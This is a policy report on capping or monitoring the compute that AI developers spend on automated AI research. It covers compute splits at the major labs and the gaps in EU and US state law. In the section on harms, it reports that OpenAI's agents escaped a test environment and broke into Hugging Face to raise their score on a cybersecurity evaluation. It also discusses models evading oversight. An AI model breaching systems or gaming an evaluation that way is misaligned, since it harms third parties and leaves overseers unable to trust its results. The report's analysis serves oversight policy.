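# Limiting the Compute Used for Automated AI Research

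## What is research compute, and why limit it?

Research compute is all the computing power an AI developer uses to improve its AI. It covers training new models, running the experiments that lead up to them, producing synthetic data (text and problems that models write for other models to learn from) and, increasingly, running AI systems that do research inside the company. Some researchers and policy groups want a way to limit research compute, or at least monitor it. They worry about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and which might keep accelerating even if nobody installed more chips.

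### Chips, FLOP and the uses of compute

AI runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar processors, which developers install by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres. Nearly all the work these chips do consists of multiplying and adding numbers. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts how many of these steps a computation uses, while FLOP/s measures how many steps chips can perform per second. A chip with a speed of 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and 10,000 such chips running at full speed for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10^25. Real workloads reach only part of the top speed because chips spend time waiting for data. A rule can limit the combined speed of the chips a company owns or the total FLOP it uses for some purpose. The two limits differ because a company with few chips can run them for longer and reach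 the same total as a company with many.

Training produces a model. Chips run a large network of adjustable numbers on text, or on tasks that a program can grade, and change the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the output. Developers first run experiments, which include small runs to test ideas, runs that fail, and whole models that are never released. The final training run produces the version that the developer releases or uses. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. External inference serves customers. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models, whether or not the public has them. This report is most concerned with one part of internal deployment, internal research inference, which is the compute that runs AI systems doing AI research. That compute is no longer negligible, since AI-driven work took about 12 percent of the research and development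 compute at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

### The feedback loop

Suppose an AI system works as a researcher at the company that built it. It reviews last week's results, thinks of a change to how models learn, writes the code and launches forty small training runs to compare the new method with the old one. Most such changes do nothing, but this one lets a model reach the same score with 5 percent less compute, so the company builds it into the next model. That model is either a slightly better researcher or an equally good one that is cheaper to run, which lets the company run more copies, and either way the next round of research starts with more talent than the last.

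Automated AI research needs chips both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments. A developer with a fixed stock of chips has to split it between these two uses, and a limit could restrict either one.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute yield a more capable model, and it is fast even with people doing most of the work. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that AI software efficiency doubles roughly every six months, with substantial uncertainty. The paper examines what happens if AI systems take over all of that work while the hardware stays fixed. If progress then gets faster and faster, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

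In a toy model from the same report, progress speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it takes more. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the papers make AI researchers more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. The company starts with one researcher, and the first doubling takes two papers, or two months. It then has two researchers, but the remaining ideas are harder to find. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, they last three months and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes only three papers, it lasts a month and a half, the one after that lasts a little over a month, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite at eight months. Physical limits would prevent this in reality, though nobody knows how far off they are.

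Forethought writes *r* for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In image recognition, the best-studied case, the research group Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, which suggests acceleration but doesn't rule out a slowdown. Even if progress slows, software could still improve quickly. With *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, it would improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

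The toy model has a major flaw: it assumes that papers require no experiments. The main dispute in this field is whether a shortage of experiment compute would slow or stop the loop, and a separate section covers that question.

No step in the loop requires a new chip, though, so limiting chip production or sales would not stop it. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy, so when training ends, the company can run a great many copies on the same cluster. Forethought estimated that the number for 2025 was probably hundreds of thousands at once, each producing about ten words per second, and expected many millions within a few years. A halt to new chips would keep the cluster from growing but would not reduce the number of copies it can already run. However, the first systems to match human experts may need thousands of seconds of computation for each second of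 an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would reduce the computation needed over time.

### The proposal and the harms it addresses

The simplest version of the proposal would cap the compute that a developer may spend on automated AI research and leave the rest of its chips available for other uses. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has worked out a conditional version. Analysts would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff out of those activities, either into serving customers and building applications or into research that makes further automation safer. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster under this plan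 than it does today. It also warns against slowing AI progress without good reason, because more capable AI could bring economic growth and new cures.

The most concrete harm is that defenders would have less time to respond. The ability of leading models to find and exploit security flaws jumped when Anthropic released Claude Mythos. IFP considers a world in which jumps at least that large happen every week, or every day. Software companies could not patch that quickly, and countermeasures to an engineered virus take longer to develop than a patch.

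Human oversight would also weaken. Developers already have trouble monitoring and controlling new models. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. If progress were much faster, methods for catching such behaviour would fall further behind models' ability to evade them, and competition would push companies to focus on keeping up with each other rather than on oversight. The situation would be worse if a model with harmful tendencies were fully in charge of building its successor.

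Another risk is that one company gains too much power. If it automates its research first, its internal models could become far more capable than any the public can use, giving it an advantage in commerce, cyber operations or persuasion that nobody outside could match. IFP calls this risk speculative and says all of these risks are hard to evaluate on existing evidence. All three risks depend on automated research greatly speeding up AI progress.

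### How much research AI does already

Most published figures come from the developers themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, states that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The models have overtaken people on experiments with a fixed goal. Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

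Claude agents also worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

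Judgement about what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and a grading model rated the best Claude model's suggestion above the human's in 64 percent of them. At 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20 percent of the time.

In September Anthropic published a more systematic count in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It grades research work on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, an AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. By August 2026 Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. It did none of the measured work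 fully autonomously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the count started from about 15,000 tasks in internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried them out and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, so Anthropic used Claude to measure Claude's own contribution.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a similar account. It announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As late as May, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than the people in its research organisation worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every one worked by a person. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and over half of the successful tasks in the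 four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The company aims to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives newer OpenAI figures. In November, agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that serves models. Some researchers were spending $23,000 a day on agents.

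These numbers measure activity, which can rise a lot before models improve any faster. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind them. Evidence on the pace is limited and mixed. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The nonprofit METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained quite unsure how to combine it.

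### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said society might need more time, but competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

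*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the launch-day list, which had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A tally in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, shows that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, so senior people were heavily over-represented.

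OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The endorsements required little of the companies at the time, because the signatories asked for the option to slow down later, not a pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said outright that they did not want a pause.

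The signatories held quite different views. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, only that there had to be a plan for carrying one out. His colleague Leo Gao thought survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longtime critic of the labs, complained that the text played down the danger of extinction, while opponents on the other side saw it as groundwork for international tyranny.

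Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by September Pachocki was calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Amodei had by then called for coordinated pacing. The July statement does not contain the word "compute". IFP finds the term "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies, and a limit on research compute is one of them.

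## How do AI labs divide their compute?

How much a limit on research compute would constrain a developer depends on how much of its compute goes to research. Developers rarely publish this, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaked financial documents, filings that companies make before going public, and Epoch AI's estimates based on both.

### OpenAI in 2024

The best-known breakdown covers OpenAI in 2024. Documents the company gave investors, which journalists later saw, listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so estimated that OpenAI used about $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates "training" from "research", so Epoch combined them into $5 billion for research and development (R&D).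 With inference, the total is roughly $7 billion.

Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced in the year to March 2025. The most expensive model was probably GPT-4.5, whose final run used somewhere between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges imply a cost of about $130 million, and the high ends about $1.2 billion. Epoch's central estimate for all the final runs combined is about $500 million.

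Final runs therefore took about 7 percent of OpenAI's compute spending, other research about 64 percent and inference about 29 percent. (With the unrounded $1.8 billion, inference comes to about 26 percent.)

The estimate changes little if the guess of a two-year spread is wrong. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over four years, its R&D compute was $7 billion and final runs took 7 percent of that. If it charged the whole cost to 2024, R&D compute was $4 billion and final runs took 12 or 13 percent. A more serious weakness is that the documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They also presumably exclude what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

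### Final runs at two Chinese developers

Final training runs also took a minority of R&D compute spending at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which suggests that OpenAI was not an exception in 2024. Both companies disclosed their R&D compute spending in the documents for their January 2026 share listings in Hong Kong. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these totals with the cost of the models the companies had released. Final runs took 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI, whose R&D compute budget was more than twenty times as large as either of theirs.

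The listing documents contain the totals but not the cost of each model. Denain and Wu started from estimates of the FLOP that each final run used and converted them into dollars:

*cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

Denain and Wu assumed a chip with a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a real workload reaches. Suppose a run uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 25 percent utilisation, and a chip costs $2 an hour. Each chip performs about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP per hour (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600 seconds), so the run needs about 3.4 million chip-hours and costs about $6.7 million. But Denain and Wu thought that utilisation could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 35 percent and the price anywhere from $1.50 to $3 an hour. With those ranges, the same run could cost anywhere from $3.6 million to almost $17 million.

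To account for uncertainty in prices and utilisation rates, they ran the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Each time, they applied the same price and utilisation rate to every model. They reasoned that both depend mostly on the market and the period, so errors in them do not average out across models. For some models the FLOP count is also uncertain, most of all for Hailuo 02, a MiniMax video generator whose final training run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers final training runs' share of MiniMax's R&D total from 22.6 percent to about 12 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That figure is too low, though, because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo.

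The paper is also inconsistent about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores. The main text uses a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent, but the appendix uses 1 to 10 percent, which would make those parts of a run about three times as expensive. Z.ai's total covers rented compute but not hardware the company owns, so the true share of final runs at Z.ai may be below 12.3 percent.

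The main finding, that final runs account for less than half of R&D compute spending, holds under most of these uncertainties. For final runs to reach half, they would have to cost about twice the central estimate at MiniMax, which is just about possible, and four times at Z.ai and five times at OpenAI, which is unlikely. The differences between the companies are much harder to interpret. Denain and Wu expected developers behind the frontier to spend less on experiments because they can copy what already works, which is consistent with the estimates for MiniMax but not for Z.ai.

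### Why dollars are not FLOP

All of these shares measure money, but a limit might count FLOP instead. Chips cost the same per hour whether they are busy or idle, and they are idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to look for a bug. Engineers prepare final runs carefully to keep the hardware busy. Suppose final runs take 10 percent of an R&D budget and reach 35 percent utilisation, while everything else reaches 15 percent. Final runs would then account for about 21 percent of the FLOP, about twice their share of the money. These utilisation rates are illustrative, because nobody has published real figures for experiments.

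Price differences also make spending a less accurate measure of compute. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of short-term capacity. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* reported that this capacity cost significantly more than it would have under multi-year contracts. A developer that rents chips at short notice can therefore spend much more without getting much more computation.

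### The split in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's total spending on cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and the share spent on research fell. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 split at roughly half R&D and half inference.

OpenAI's audited accounts give a partial check. *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (The Energy Mag, 2026) says the Financial Times obtained figures showing about $34 billion of spending that year, including roughly $19 billion on R&D. R&D includes salaries as well as compute, but TechSpot reported that $10.59 billion of the R&D spending went to Microsoft, then one of OpenAI's main suppliers of compute. If nearly all of that money paid for compute, research made up closer to two thirds of OpenAI's compute spending than half.

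Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or about 60 and 40 percent. The R&D figure comes from a press report of Anthropic's spending on model training. Epoch calculated the inference figure from $4.5 billion of revenue and a reported gross margin of 40 percent, treating the entire cost of revenue as inference. It calls the result somewhat speculative. The two Chinese companies spent a much larger share of their compute budgets on R&D, about 79 percent at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and about 95 percent at Z.ai in the first half. Z.ai spent only $9 million on inference in those six months.

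The listing documents that Anthropic made public in October 2026 contain better totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that compute was the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter, when revenue was $11.6 billion. An amended filing added the third quarter, and Sacra's *Anthropic* gives $9.863 billion for compute and infrastructure in those three months and $18.808 billion for the first nine months of the year, compared with $4.381 billion in the same months of 2025. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, calculates that OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly than Anthropic's, roughly tripling each year. These totals combine the compute used to serve customers with compute for other uses, so they can't be used to update the 60-40 split.

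SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), reported $16.44 billion of capital spending in its AI business for the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). This figure is a poor measure of how much compute goes to research, because capital spending pays for chips and buildings that will last for years, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to other developers. Anthropic alone has signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

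### Total compute per developer

Counting chips avoids some of the problems with using prices. Epoch AI estimated how much computing capacity five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research and inference combined. It measured capacity in H100-equivalents, converting each chip to a number of Nvidia H100s based on its top speed.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
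|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's fleet has a combined peak speed of about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s by Epoch's measure, which counts 8-bit arithmetic. For most models, Denain and Wu assumed 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs half as fast, so a FLOP count also depends on numerical precision.

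Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how many chips OpenAI uses from the power capacity of its data centres, which OpenAI disclosed as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, and divided the power by what each type draws once installed. As a check, it also converted OpenAI's cloud spending into chips at market prices. The two methods agree closely for the end of 2025, at 1.74 and 1.64 million chips, but are further apart for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

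The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 was only about 42 percent of OpenAI's. The bill may be lower because Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year, or because the Amazon and Google chips it relies on heavily are cheaper. The memo could also be wrong.

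The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have wide ranges because their parent companies use AI chips for many other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes Google's split as particularly hard to work out. Google expected just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026, but that business both rents chips to outsiders and runs DeepMind's Gemini models for corporate customers.

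Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch includes this compute in Anthropic's total, since Anthropic pays for it, but leaves it out of OpenAI's, since OpenAI did not pay for it. Counting the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models could raise OpenAI's total by up to about a quarter. However, OpenAI probably could not have moved those chips to research, because it did not control them.

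The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the rest of the industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

### What moves the split

Customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record spending on data centres. When chips are scarce, a developer that wants to serve more customers has to take capacity from research or pay more for extra capacity. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts appear to be an example of paying more. Over a longer period, however, revenue from customers also supports research by funding the next cluster. OpenAI's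 R&D compute spending rose between 2024 and 2025 even though its research share fell.

Reinforcement learning shifts research compute toward inference, because most of the computation goes into generating the model's many attempts at each task. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses round numbers to illustrate the effect on training budgets. Under the older approach, a developer might spend $200 million on pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, and $2 million on the training that follows. With the newer methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training give equal performance.

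OpenAI's final run for GPT-5 therefore probably used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. The company's R&D compute spending still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, partly because the new methods need a lot of testing. So a developer that spends less on final runs isn't necessarily doing less research. According to Epoch AI, developers said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the same pace for only one or two more years before it outgrew their data centres.

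Synthetic data makes compute even harder to categorize. When a large model generates training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's training compute should include the compute used to generate the data, or even the compute used to train the large model. Epoch raises this question but does not answer it. This report's definition of research compute includes the compute used to generate the data either way, but a developer's accounts might list it under training, research or inference.

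Inference for internal research is the newest use of AI labs' chips, and developers have strong reasons to expand it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI. He also notes the prospectus's warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

### The missing number

Developers largely don't disclose how much compute they use to run AI systems as researchers. None of the breakdowns above lists it separately, and it could be counted under R&D or included in ordinary inference. OpenAI has published how many hours its agents work, and Anthropic has published how much of its code Claude writes, but converting either figure into FLOP would require knowing which models ran and how much output they generated.

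The most useful figure is still the 12 percent of R&D compute that Anthropic used for AI-driven work in one week of July 2026. If that week was typical, and if R&D still took 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, as in 2025, AI-driven work cost roughly $700 million in the third quarter, more than OpenAI spent on all its final training runs in 2024. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, and the 12 percent may include compute for experiments that the AI systems launched as well as compute for running the systems themselves. Regular disclosure would replace this guesswork and might also give warning of a speed-up, though outsiders would still need a way to audit the figures.

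## Why do training-run thresholds miss research compute?

No law in the EU, California or New York limits research compute or requires developers to report how much they use in total. The main AI safety laws there cover individual models, and their strictest rules apply once a model's training has used a certain amount of compute. These training-run thresholds miss most research compute because experiments are usually too small to reach them. Even when a model reaches a threshold, its developer can use it for AI research inside the company with few legal duties.

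### What counts towards a threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed this threshold. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that developers should generally count toward the total all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100.

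The guidelines also let developers exclude some compute, including what they use for safety evaluations and for training an older model from which the new one learns. The most important exclusion for research covers compute that improves a model only "through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's examples are exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training techniques, and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards. Much of the compute used for experiments fits this description.

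This wording may not suit automated research. If an AI agent runs an experiment, interprets the result and uses it to change the next training run, no human has learnt the lesson. The exclusion would not apply if read literally, and the developer might have to count the experiment's compute and perhaps the compute that ran the agent. The guidelines don't discuss this case. They are not binding, and the Commission expects to revise the list as technology changes.

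*California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's online copy of the law, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law-firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Neither definition mentions synthetic data, failed experiments or the compute that runs AI researchers.

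Some experiments count under the state laws. A trial run of more than 10^26 operations produces a "frontier model" even if the developer never releases it. So does a small reinforcement learning experiment on a model that is already above the threshold, because the laws add the new compute to the old. But the laws don't combine the compute of separate experiments that start from scratch. A thousand runs of 10^24 operations each would produce a thousand models below the threshold, even if all the runs helped to design the same final model.

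*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using training-run thresholds as a first filter to find potentially risky models that deserve closer examination. A small failed model is unlikely to do much harm by itself, but the worry about a feedback loop is about what the developer learns across all its experiments.

One alternative is to count compute by project. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting everything a project uses, but acknowledges that which activities to include is unresolved. This would include many experiments, but a developer may test an idea once and then use it in five models or in none, so someone would have to decide which project the test counts toward.

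### How many experiments fit below the line

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a million chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and runs them all year at 30 percent utilisation. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the chips perform about 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is enough to train about 95 models at the 10^26 FLOP threshold used in California and New York, or to run about 9,500 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each. If the developer divided its chips into 100 groups of 10,000, each group would finish an experiment about every four days. Each experiment would use a hundredth of the California and New York threshold and a tenth of the EU's.

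A million such chips is a little less than Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total capacity at the end of 2025. A real developer would need many of its chips to serve customers, but with half the chips at half the utilisation, it could still run almost 2,400 experiments a year.

A lower threshold would not help much. If it were 10^24 FLOP, the developer could run smaller experiments, and the law would also cover companies and universities with far less compute. The EU already has a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission generally considers a model that produces text, speech, images or video to be general-purpose. All 9,500 experiments would exceed it. However, the Act's definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before they put anything on the market. The Commission also considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training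 run, which may come after smaller experimental runs.

### Internal use in California and New York

For models above the threshold, SB 53 puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model extensively in-house, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

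The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The public does not see these summaries. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments removed assessments of internal models from the bill's public disclosure requirements.

SB 53 also requires a public report on each new frontier model, but only when the developer makes the model available to someone outside the company. A company can therefore use a model for AI research for months before the report is due, and the law doesn't require it to disclose how much compute that research uses. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in which a model helps to make a weapon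 of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. It doesn't cover faster AI research in itself. A developer might assess automated research as a route to one of these outcomes, but it has a lot of discretion. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

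New York's rules for internal use are nearly the same. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the duty to send regular summaries matches California's, except that the regulator must approve any schedule other than quarterly. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement listing its owners and contacts before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, even if the model stays internal. The state office can require more information, but the law doesn't require any about compute.

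These incident rules generally cover only death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. IFP concludes that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Governments can also learn late that a powerful internal model exists. Dave Kasten, quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it.

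### Internal use in the EU

EU duties for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the EU market. They then cover the model's whole life, including its development and any internal use. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that the code also calls for developers to describe how they use a model to build other models.

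It is much less clear whether the EU AI Act's duties for models apply to a model that stays inside the company. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory text, says that the duties do not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Yet the next sentence says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to the relevant duties. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use as placement on the market if it is essential for a product or service, but they don't say whether using a model to develop the next product is essential in this sense.

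Pistillo considers the question open but sets out an argument that the Act applies. To do research, a model needs tools and access to computers, which make it part of a larger AI system. A developer that starts to use that system itself "puts it into service". Under Recital 97, a model inside such a system counts as being on the market. The argument is weaker for a company that does its AI research in the United States, because the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the Union".

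The Act also exempts AI that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly because the Act treats product-oriented research separately. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction, limiting its category of scientific research to less than a tonne of a substance per year under controlled conditions. By analogy, thousands of AI agents working to improve a commercial model would look more like product development than laboratory science. Even under this narrow reading, the law would still not cover most experiments. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, notes that the Act separately excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service.

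### The 2023 US order

A US rule that no longer exists came closer to measuring research compute. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required companies to report the location and total computing power of each large computing cluster. A cluster counted as large if its chips were in one data centre, had fast connections between them and had a combined top speed above 10^20 FLOP/s.

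About 100,000 of the chips in the example above would reach that speed. If all million were in one data centre, they would have ten times the threshold speed, whether the developer used them for one huge model or for 9,500 experiments. But the government would have learned only how much capacity the company had, not how the company divided it between research and customers. Unlike some later proposals, the order did not limit the size of clusters. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

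### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the broadest bipartisan bill on internal use. Rep. Jay Obernolte announced it on July 23 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Like the state laws, it would require developers to publish a framework that covers internal deployment, send the government confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents.

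The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). In principle, the government could use this power to stop a developer from running a particular model as a researcher. But because it would be an emergency power over one model, the developer could presumably keep using its chips for other research. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* reports that provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable. The bill would also stop states from creating new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

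LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House and records no action since it was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In June, Transformer doubted that an earlier, broader draft would get far, because House Democrats planned to oppose it and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

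The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, addresses automated research more directly. IFP says it would require reports on internal models, including any that had shown, "when unprompted", that they could materially accelerate or automate AI research. This trigger depends on what a model can do rather than on its training compute. However, the word "unprompted" could make it very narrow, because AI systems doing research normally work on tasks people give them. IFP's report on pacing described the bill as still before Congress.

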